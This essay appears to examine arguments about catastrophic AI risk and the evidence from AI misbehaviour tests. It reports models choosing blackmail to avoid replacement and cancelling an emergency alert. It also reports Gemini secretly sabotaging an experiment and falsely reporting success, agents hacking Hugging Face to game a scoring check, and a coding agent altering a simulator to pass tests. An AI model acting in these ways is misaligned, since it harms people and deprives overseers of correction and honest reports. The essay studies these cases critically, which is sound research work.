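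The same question dominates the debate about jobs. Truong and colleagues traced 23 disagreements over AI and employment to beliefs about cause and effect, and 70% of these were about whether the history of earlier technologies is a reliable guide. The percentage is imprecise because the sample is small, but both sides would gain more from studying how AI differs from earlier machines than from adding examples to their lists.

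### Galaxy brain resistance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies the idea of proving too much to whole styles of argument as well as single arguments. In a 2025 essay, quoted in *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance*, he asks how hard it is to misuse a style of thinking to defend whatever you had already decided for other reasons. "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it reaches a ridiculous conclusion. Buterin writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing," and compares his test to falsifiability in science.

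A researcher who worries about AI might be offered a well-paid job at a company that is racing to build more powerful systems. She tells herself that it is better for a careful person to have the job than a careless one. She could say the same about working for a tobacco company or an arms smuggler, so the reasoning is very easy to misuse. To improve it, she would have to name a decision she expects to influence and find evidence that people in similar jobs have influenced such decisions before.

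According to *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance*, Buterin recommends two defences, which are to hold some moral principles firmly enough that clever reasoning can't override them and to avoid incentives that would distort your judgement. On both grounds, he advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress towards the most advanced, fully autonomous AI.

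The climber argument shows why firm principles can be useful. If we should always do whatever has the best expected result, its premises seem to imply that we should push the climber off the rock at 4 feet. In the case of AI, they would imply that we should deliberately cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people now to prevent a worse one later. Cappelen and colleagues don't propose this, and their fourth premise is only that we should avoid making things worse. But someone willing to do harm now to prevent greater harm later can justify almost any act by imagining a large enough disaster. People who follow a rule against killing won't act on that reasoning, even when nobody can find the mistake in it.

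People can choose firm principles to suit the side they are already on. "Never obstruct scientific progress" and "never build anything that might kill everyone" are both simple and hard to argue around, but they lead to opposite conclusions about AI. A rule may also be wrong, and someone who refuses to listen to any argument against it won't find out.

Failing the test doesn't show that a conclusion is false, either. Cost-benefit analysis can support almost any project if the analyst can invent the numbers, but it is still a sensible way to decide whether to build a bridge when engineers have measured the traffic and the costs. Reductio ad absurdum is just as flexible, since a critic can make nearly any view absurd by exaggerating it first, but mathematicians couldn't do without it. "Galaxy brain" is an easy accusation to make against any long argument with an unwelcome conclusion. Someone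 could have made it against Fresnel, whose elaborate calculations implied a bright spot in the middle of a shadow.

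## From imperfect goals to catastrophe

The best-known argument about AI that critics accuse of leaping to an extreme starts from a modest truth. Nobody can write down exactly what people want, so an AI system's goals will be at least slightly wrong. The conclusion is that everyone dies. The argument gets from one to the other by assuming that a powerful enough system, pursuing a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can, will push the world into a state that people can't survive.

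### The argument step by step

Several writers supplied the parts, and no wording is standard. A fair version runs like this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals and are much better than people at achieving them.
2. Those goals will differ, at least slightly, from what people want.
3. A system that pursues its goal as far as possible will push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme.
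4. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so the system will seek both.
5. The system will be able to take what it seeks, including things that people need to live.

The conclusion is that building such systems leads to catastrophe. The claim about extremes is associated above all with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned that a system optimising only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. People who make the argument usually assume that this always happens, but Russell wrote only that it often does.

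Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a wide public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but their version relies less on small errors. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes them as saying that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". If an AI's goals are very wrong from the start, nothing has to magnify a small mistake. Showing that slight errors are harmless therefore answers the common form of the argument but not the book's version.

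### Different goals, same means

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even an AI with a harmless goal may do harm, because its goal gives it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. He illustrates self-protection with a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot that wants to play good chess has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. He calls such tendencies drives and defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the original definition already allows for counterforces.

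*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Certain means improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Even a modest goal can call for unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that all 32 meet the specification, so it keeps checking and gathers resources for more checks. He adds that this continues without end only if the AI has nothing better to do and the checks have no relevant downside. Suppose that success is worth 1, the AI begins with a doubt of 1 in 1,000, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining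 doubt. The first check is worth 0.0009, the second 0.00009, the third 0.000009 and the fourth 0.0000009. The AI never stops if checks have no downside, but if each has a downside of 0.000001, it stops after three because the fourth is worth less than that.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals could acquire more resources with very little effort. It would only have to launch one spacecraft able to copy itself, and the copies would collect the resources of other star systems. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to defend it. But an agent without such technology may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything. An agent may even change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives a similar case,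 in which a criminal AI agrees to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid prison.

In 2012 Bostrom concluded that an AI calculating the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. By 2014, as the philosopher Gallow notes, he was arguing that instrumental convergence gives us reason to think existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. To show that an AI will by default do what it has a reason to do, he needs to show that nothing outweighs that reason. For example, almost everyone has a reason to want more money, but few people rob banks. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the early arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to express them mathematically.

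### When neglect is fatal

Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of water between crops, which get *x*, and another use, which gets *y*. Its instructions cover only the crops, so its proxy, the measurable target that stands in for what people want, is *x*. It will therefore give the crops as much water as it can.

The harm this does depends on the other use. If it is drinking water, people can't do without it, so we might measure the true value of a division as ln *x* + ln *y*, which falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. If it is ornamental fountains, √*x* + √*y* is more suitable.

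| Crops (*x*) | Other use (*y*) | Value if *y* is drinking water | Value if *y* is fountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| 99.999999 | 0.000001 | −9.2 | 10.0 |

In both cases the proxy is a good guide at first, since moving water to dry fields helps everyone until the division is equal. The system then goes too far and ends up at the same extreme in both. People lose less than a third of the best possible value if the water is for fountains, but there is no limit to how bad things get if it is for drinking. Both cases have the same wrong goal and the same strong optimisation, so we can't tell from these alone whether to expect a catastrophe.

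### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot receives a fixed proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it increases the proxy as far as the resources allow. If two conditions hold, then for any outcome you name, the robot will eventually produce one at least as bad, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

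- **Every extreme is impossible or bad.** For any level of utility, the possible worlds that are at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. If the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
- **A neglected attribute can fall far enough.** Something that the proxy leaves out has a very low minimum, so people's lives become as bad as the named outcome before the attribute gets there.

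If the set isn't compact, the guarantee fails. For some proxy, the robot can push the score as high as it will go while repeatedly returning to a world that people find acceptable.

The drinking water example meets both conditions if we measure water on a logarithmic scale. The fountain example fails the second condition, because *y* reaches its minimum of zero while the total value is still 10. Both curves have diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit of water adds less value than the last, so diminishing returns alone aren't enough to produce a catastrophe.

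Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, about 30% below the best possible. The loss gets no larger because the resource limit uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

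The theorem also assumes that nobody corrects the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it, then with a suitable proxy, every gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. People can instead give the robot the attributes they currently care about most, let it work for a short time, and then choose again. They are certain to benefit if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than they can react. Someone who starts with 10 units of water on the crops and checks after every 10 units will stop at 50. If the robot moves 89.99 units before the first check, almost no drinking water is left.

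Correction works only if the robot lets people change its goal. Bostrom expects an AI to resist this because it would judge the change by its present goal, as Häggström's paperclip maker does. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe therefore depends on whether AI systems will accept correction, which the theorem doesn't address.

### Goodhart's law at the extremes

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", doesn't cover how bad the results will be.

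Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring plan out of many, and each score is the plan's true value plus a random error. If value and error follow bell curves of the same width, the winner's true value is about 2.3 standard deviations above average among 1,000 plans and about 3.4 above among a million. The winner's score tends to be higher than its true value, but searching more plans still finds better ones. If huge errors are far more common than huge values, the top score will be mostly error, and the winning plan will be about as good as one picked at random. Even then, Goodhart's law leads only to an average plan, which is catastrophic only if average plans are terrible.

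Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that imperfect goals are catastrophic in a very capable system. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and we probably could not live in the result. On this account, the danger comes from competence. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which they set above the outcome of the random goal and no higher than the outcome of the harmless, useless robot.

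They then ask how much information a designer must supply to make a fixed goal safe. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If a share *q* of outcomes is safe, and the designer wants a safe result with probability *s*, the goal must contain at least

(1/*a*) × [*s* log₂(*s*/*q*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*))] bits

of information about what people want. Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. It matters because many safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the goal has to identify plenty of alternatives.

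If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of safety, the minimum is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel, and AI companies train their models on far more. The true requirement could be much higher than this minimum, but the formula doesn't show that it is.

Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives a number that large only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes about as much information as describing it completely. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the system generalise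 perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them, and Marklund and colleagues leave fuller treatment to future work. Optimists and pessimists disagree about exactly this question of how well AI generalises from examples of what people want.

Their practical example is easier to accept. A coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is meant to reduce power cuts and pass safety tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because sensors shut equipment down to protect it, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Engineers could forbid either trick once they knew about it, but they can't list every trick in advance.

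Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimisation can be beneficial. However little information a goal is allowed to contain, some goal of that size leads a suitably restrained agent to do better than the harmless baseline. Developers already restrain their models by keeping them close to an earlier version or stopping training early. But a restrained system may never achieve what people wanted a powerful one for, such as finding a cure for cancer.

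### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, examined the bridging assumptions one by one in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that people's values differ, even after long reflection. Most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as equivalent to extinction. A future shaped by an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse. The pessimist therefore has to show that an AI's goals will be too far from ours, not just that they will be imperfect.

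Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. For example, an AI that understood everything we care about except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this error comes from leaving out a whole component of value, and she doubts that training produces such errors. An AI trained on thousands of photographs of faces hardly ever leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might.

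The water example supports her distinction. Suppose the system does count drinking water, but gives it the wrong weight.

| Weight on drinking water (correct weight: 1) | Drinking water supplied | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 0.9 | 47.4 | 7.82 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0 | falls without limit |

An error of a tenth in the weight does almost no harm. People still have some water if the weight is 100 times too small, and they lose all of it only if the weight is zero.

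Defenders of the argument can reply that a weight of zero may be hard to notice. If the system counts water that passes through a meter, it may run the same water through all day, giving no weight to what people drink. They can also object that drawing a typical face is different from searching for the image that scores highest as a face. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that would score highly with networks good at recognising objects. Some of the images they found were unrecognisable to people, but the networks labelled them with near-certainty. A network can therefore learn a concept well enough for ordinary use and still be unsafe to optimise against.

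Grace raises another difficulty for her own side. An AI might understand it is in training and pretend to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue a different one. Its real goal could then be almost anything, and the comparison with faces would not be reassuring. She thinks the difference could be very small if developers avoid creating such a system, but whether they can is a separate question.

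### How single-minded would it be?

A system that always does whatever best serves one goal has a reason to control anything that might help. Grace accepts this but notes that no real system is like that, because working out the best action every time would take an impossible amount of computing. Real systems lie on a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a system that opens the windows at sensible times, to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at the right temperature. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, go north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to get houses tidied.

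Companies want systems that finish jobs without constant instructions, which pushes the systems along the spectrum towards strong optimisation. But if strong optimisers tend to do damage, customers will prefer milder ones, just as employers often choose staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Omohundro answers that systems able to improve themselves will try to become more consistent. They will clarify their goals, express them as a single measure of utility, and protect that measure from change. An agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, since someone could offer it a series of trades that each look good but together leave it poorer.

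Bostrom is more cautious about a related problem, inconsistent beliefs about probability. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by leaving such beliefs alone, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Grace adds that an agent may fail when it tries to make its preferences consistent. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to like oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. There may well be pressure towards consistency, but nobody has measured how strong it is or how much consistency a catastrophe would require.

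A strong optimiser is also much less dangerous if it cares only about the near future. A chess player who wants only to win her current timed game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for lessons. People rarely plan a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI to do so. The defender replies that some valuable work, such as running a company, requires plans lasting years, and an AI might start to care about these long-term results for their own sake.

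Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective produced by today's industrial development methods. But an objective does harm only if something maximises it. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the model, and a frozen model isn't explicitly maximising anything. It may still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues describe finding the conditions under which frozen models are safe as an important open problem. Until someone solves it, the theorem is a warning about what would happen if a trained model turned out to be a strong optimiser, and we need other evidence to judge whether it will.

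### Would it win?

The argument also assumes that a system cleverer than any person could overpower humanity. Grace compares Alice, a genius of the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he can use what millions of other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took some 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would probably not manage such a project alone either.

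This is a good objection to a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system. It is a weaker objection to a takeover by a large number of such systems, since a company that can run one copy of a model can usually run many. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, but she expects they might still be short of legal rights, money and trust, at least for a while.

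### Do you get what you train for?

Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about alien preferences with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would like ice cream. They argue that developers likewise can't predict what an AI will want once it has more power than it had in training. In their example, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to care about red barns, but it might equally care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since any of these would lead it to paint the barn.

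Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could act on the brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent, the method used to train AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it resembles learning more than evolution. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably learn to condemn it too.

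The difference they describe is real and weakens the analogy, but their own example is less reassuring than they suggest. Merchants in medieval Europe grew up under such a ban, and some of them devised contracts that paid interest under another name. They had learned the rule, but it hadn't removed their other desires. Training on many varied cases narrows the range of desires that fit them, but we don't know whether it narrows the range enough.

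The blogger who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% reached that figure in a review of this book. He thinks that rewarding good behaviour in many different situations will probably produce a well-behaved AI. He also sees no reason to expect the AI to have a goal without limits, since most people's aims in life don't require them to conquer the Earth. Setting both of his 30% estimates for training failure to 100% would raise the overall risk from 2.6% to 29%. That is still far below the book's near-certainty, so he also disagrees with later steps in its argument, chiefly about whether a near-miss would persuade people to shut the AI down.

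### Can the theory be wrong?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to refute. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and it hardly ever plots against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a friendly manner is weak evidence, because companies train their models to have one. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. She could be, but the suspicion is absurd without specific evidence. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science. Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute, though this doesn't make their argument any worse.

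Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the book. One pointed out that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so we should expect the lack of evidence from weaker systems. If a person can think of a way to deceive the people training an AI, a future AI could presumably think of it too. Another said that the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

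If the theory predicts the same behaviour from today's systems as its rivals do, as this defence holds, that behaviour can't count for or against it. But Yudkowsky and Soares want some of it to count in their favour. In their online appendix, they list cases of AI misbehaviour that they say look just like what the theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour in these cases is distinctly human. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks such misbehaviour is 90% likely if the theory is true and 60% likely if it is false. Seeing the misbehaviour should raise her confidence to 60%, and looking carefully and finding none should lower it to 20%. Anyone who accepts the first adjustment has to accept the second, which leaves the theory open to refutation.

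Barnett and colleagues rely on a forecast of their own. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems, and Barnett and colleagues expect this trend to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares object, much as Yampolskiy did, that we won't get a second attempt once an AI can defeat us. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between harmless and unbeatable. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off, but it can't conquer the world. They say AI systems will spend time at similar levels of power while people learn to manage them.

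That is plausible if AI becomes powerful slowly and its failures are visible while they are still small. But GPT-1 could barely write a coherent paragraph, and even GPT-5 could never have defeated anyone who tried to change it. The forecast extrapolates from systems that people could correct at will to systems that might be able to resist correction.

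## What a few cases of AI misbehaviour can show

AI models have lied, cheated and broken into computers during tests. Some people argue that a model misbehaved in a test, so AI will turn on us. Others argue that it was only a test, so there is no danger. Both premises are true, but the first conclusion follows only if models will behave the same way outside the test, with far more power, and the second follows only if whatever caused the misbehaviour exists only in tests.

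Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told several audiences. In his telling, GPT-4 couldn't solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker grew suspicious, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Harari concluded that AI can already manipulate people. He didn't mention that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. GPT-4 did make up the excuse, so the story shows that it could lie convincingly when a task called for it, but it is very weak evidence about whether GPT-4 would set out to deceive anybody.

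The essay's author then goes to the opposite extreme, concluding that we have no reason to fear that AI will trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown unless we tell it to. The best-known anecdotes are misleading, which removes a reason for alarm but doesn't show that AI is safe. The author also relies on a theory that only something that must constantly maintain itself, as a living body does, can care about surviving. Even if that is right, an AI could trick people for some other purpose. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom the author interviewed, warns that an AI with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

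### An experiment in blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read the company's emails, which revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the researchers had left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and the model usually chose blackmail.

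Anthropic later tested 16 models from several companies in scenarios of this kind, under the name "agentic misalignment". (An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as sending emails or running programs.) Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The Decoder adds that these figures come from a text-only version of the test, and that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's own models. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most of them cancelled the alert when they faced replacement and the executive's plans also conflicted with their goal.

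The 96% is a conditional probability. It is the chance of blackmail given that a model is about to lose its place, knows a damaging secret about the person responsible, and has no other way out. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often models get into that position:

blackmail per use = (share of uses with such a situation) × (share of those situations that end in blackmail).

Anthropic measured how often a model resorted to blackmail in the test situation, but not how often real use creates such a situation. At a 96% rate, there would be about one case of blackmail per million uses if the situation arose once in a million uses, and 960 if it arose once in a thousand. Anthropic's researchers said that real workplaces usually give an AI options other than failing or causing harm.

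They also argued that the consistency across companies pointed to a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's methods. That is a fair inference about the cause, but testing 16 models in the same few scenarios shows much more about how behaviour varies between models than between situations, and a forecast about ordinary use depends on both.

### What the ape researchers got wrong

A month later, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticised this whole line of research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978 many experts believed that apes could use language.

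The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace published these results and the funding disappeared. The earlier researchers had started from a real observation, a chimpanzee making two apt signs in a row. But they had never counted how often apes made signs that meant nothing, so they couldn't tell whether "water bird" was more than luck.

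Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals). They say that it often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models can hide their abilities, but it is also what we would expect from a model that follows instructions.

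Researchers have reported that a model told to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down sometimes resists shutdown. As a better experiment, Summerfield and colleagues propose giving a model the same kind of conflict in a harmless story. They would tell it to recommend one dessert and then let it learn that another is better. If it wavers just as often over desserts, its behaviour over shutdown may show only that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently. If it wavers much more over shutdown, something about shutdown matters.

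Critics object to the blackmail experiment because the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but provides little evidence of their propensity to do it unprompted. The critics compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, since we can't infer from the performance how the actor behaves at home.

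### What a contrived test is good for

The strength of this criticism depends on what the experiment is supposed to prove. It gives hardly any support to the claim that AI agents often blackmail people, but a single clear case, however contrived, is enough to refute the claim that a model's training ensures it will never blackmail anyone. Engineers test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry for a similar reason. Anthropic described its work as a stress test from the start and was open about the forced choice, so it was mainly other people who made the claim without these qualifications.

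The comparison with actors is also less comforting than it sounds, because an AI agent playing a ruthless employee may have a real email account and could do harm with it, while an actor playing a gangster has only props. The comparison is still useful for predicting behaviour, since a model that plays one part in one story may play another in the next.

Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that we should accept weak evidence of scheming because scheming would be so dangerous. They answer that the importance of a claim shouldn't affect how we judge its truth. They are right about belief, but we can still decide to take precautions against something we think is unlikely, as with the flood bank in the first section. They grant that waiting for every control experiment may mean publishing too late, because AI is improving quickly and chimpanzees weren't. They also say that they don't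 consider scheming impossible, or even unlikely, in future models, so anyone who cites them to show that there is no danger is making the second leap.

### Passing the test

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. That is a large drop from 96%, but it could be either because developers made the models better behaved in general or because they taught them how to behave in situations that look like the test.

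Anthropic's experiments show that a model can do well on a test of misbehaviour and still misbehave in other situations. After training on artificial scenarios resembling the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In another experiment, training a model on good behaviour in scenarios similar to the test lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%. A far smaller set of examples, in which the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, produced the same improvement. That result is more encouraging than a perfect score, because the training hardly resembled the test.

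A test also becomes less useful as it becomes widely known. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to use the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario to measure whether a new prompting method reduces harm. The models refused with or without the method, apart from some blackmail answers that hit a length limit mid-refusal, so there was no harm to reduce. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

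*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for such scenarios. In one, an AI agent works for a fictional research team that plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own states. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly, for instance by arranging for the procedure to do nothing and then reporting success. Another model, Kimi K2.6, acted secretly once in 20 runs. The other ten models never acted secretly in a combined 200 runs, although all of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly.

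Gemini may only have been playing along with what it took to be a test, but the evidence is too limited to settle this. In 12 of its 20 runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, we can infer almost nothing from the difference, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while watching how certain models responded, so a model may have a low score only because they didn't find a scenario in which it would misbehave.

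### A small cause with a wide effect

Summerfield and colleagues praise *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) for testing carefully how far a harmful behaviour spreads. The researchers gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure computer code without warning the user. When they then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

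The researchers also ran the controls that the ape studies lacked. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the flawed code can't be the whole explanation, and it seems to matter that the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user.

This is a real case of a small cause with a wide effect, since training on a few thousand pieces of bad code changed what a model said about humanity. But the same experiment disproves the claim that any flaw in training corrupts a model completely. The version with the security class also contained plenty of flawed code and did no wider harm, and even the affected model gave acceptable answers to most of the questions.

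Later work by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirms that the resulting misalignment is broad but varies from one question to the next. They found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards, so how far the damage spreads depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. They also varied the pace of the training, but found no convincing version that learned the narrow task equally well with less of the wider harm.

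Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although this material had nothing to do with the blackmail scenario. A pessimist who cites emergent misalignment as evidence that small errors spread should also expect some corrections to spread. We can't tell from either result which will spread further in a much more capable model.

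### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

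The agents seem to have had a narrow motive. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. They expected the scoring system to check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. The investigators understand that OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

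This is strong evidence of capability. The agents divided up the work and, against a real company's computers, achieved together what none could have done alone. As for tendency, the finding shows that agents may go well beyond their assignment for a score, even when they recognise that they are doing so. That fits the theory that very different goals can make the same harmful means useful. But the finding doesn't suggest that the agents wanted power for its own sake or wished anyone harm.

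It is harder to learn from a few cases how often AIs misbehave. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 that had found the messages, but OpenAI may have launched many more. If it launched 20,000, 3.5% joined the attack, and if it launched 70,000, 1% did. The agents also read each other's messages and recruited one another, so in some ways the attack was a single case of misbehaviour rather than 700.

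The account of the motive has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They inferred the motive partly from the written reasoning of the agents they were investigating, which doesn't always reflect what determines a model's behaviour. But those agents' actions support the same conclusion, because most of their projects before the attack were attempts to fool the scoring system.

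Later that month AISI, whose researchers had written the ape-language criticism, found something similar in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

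| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

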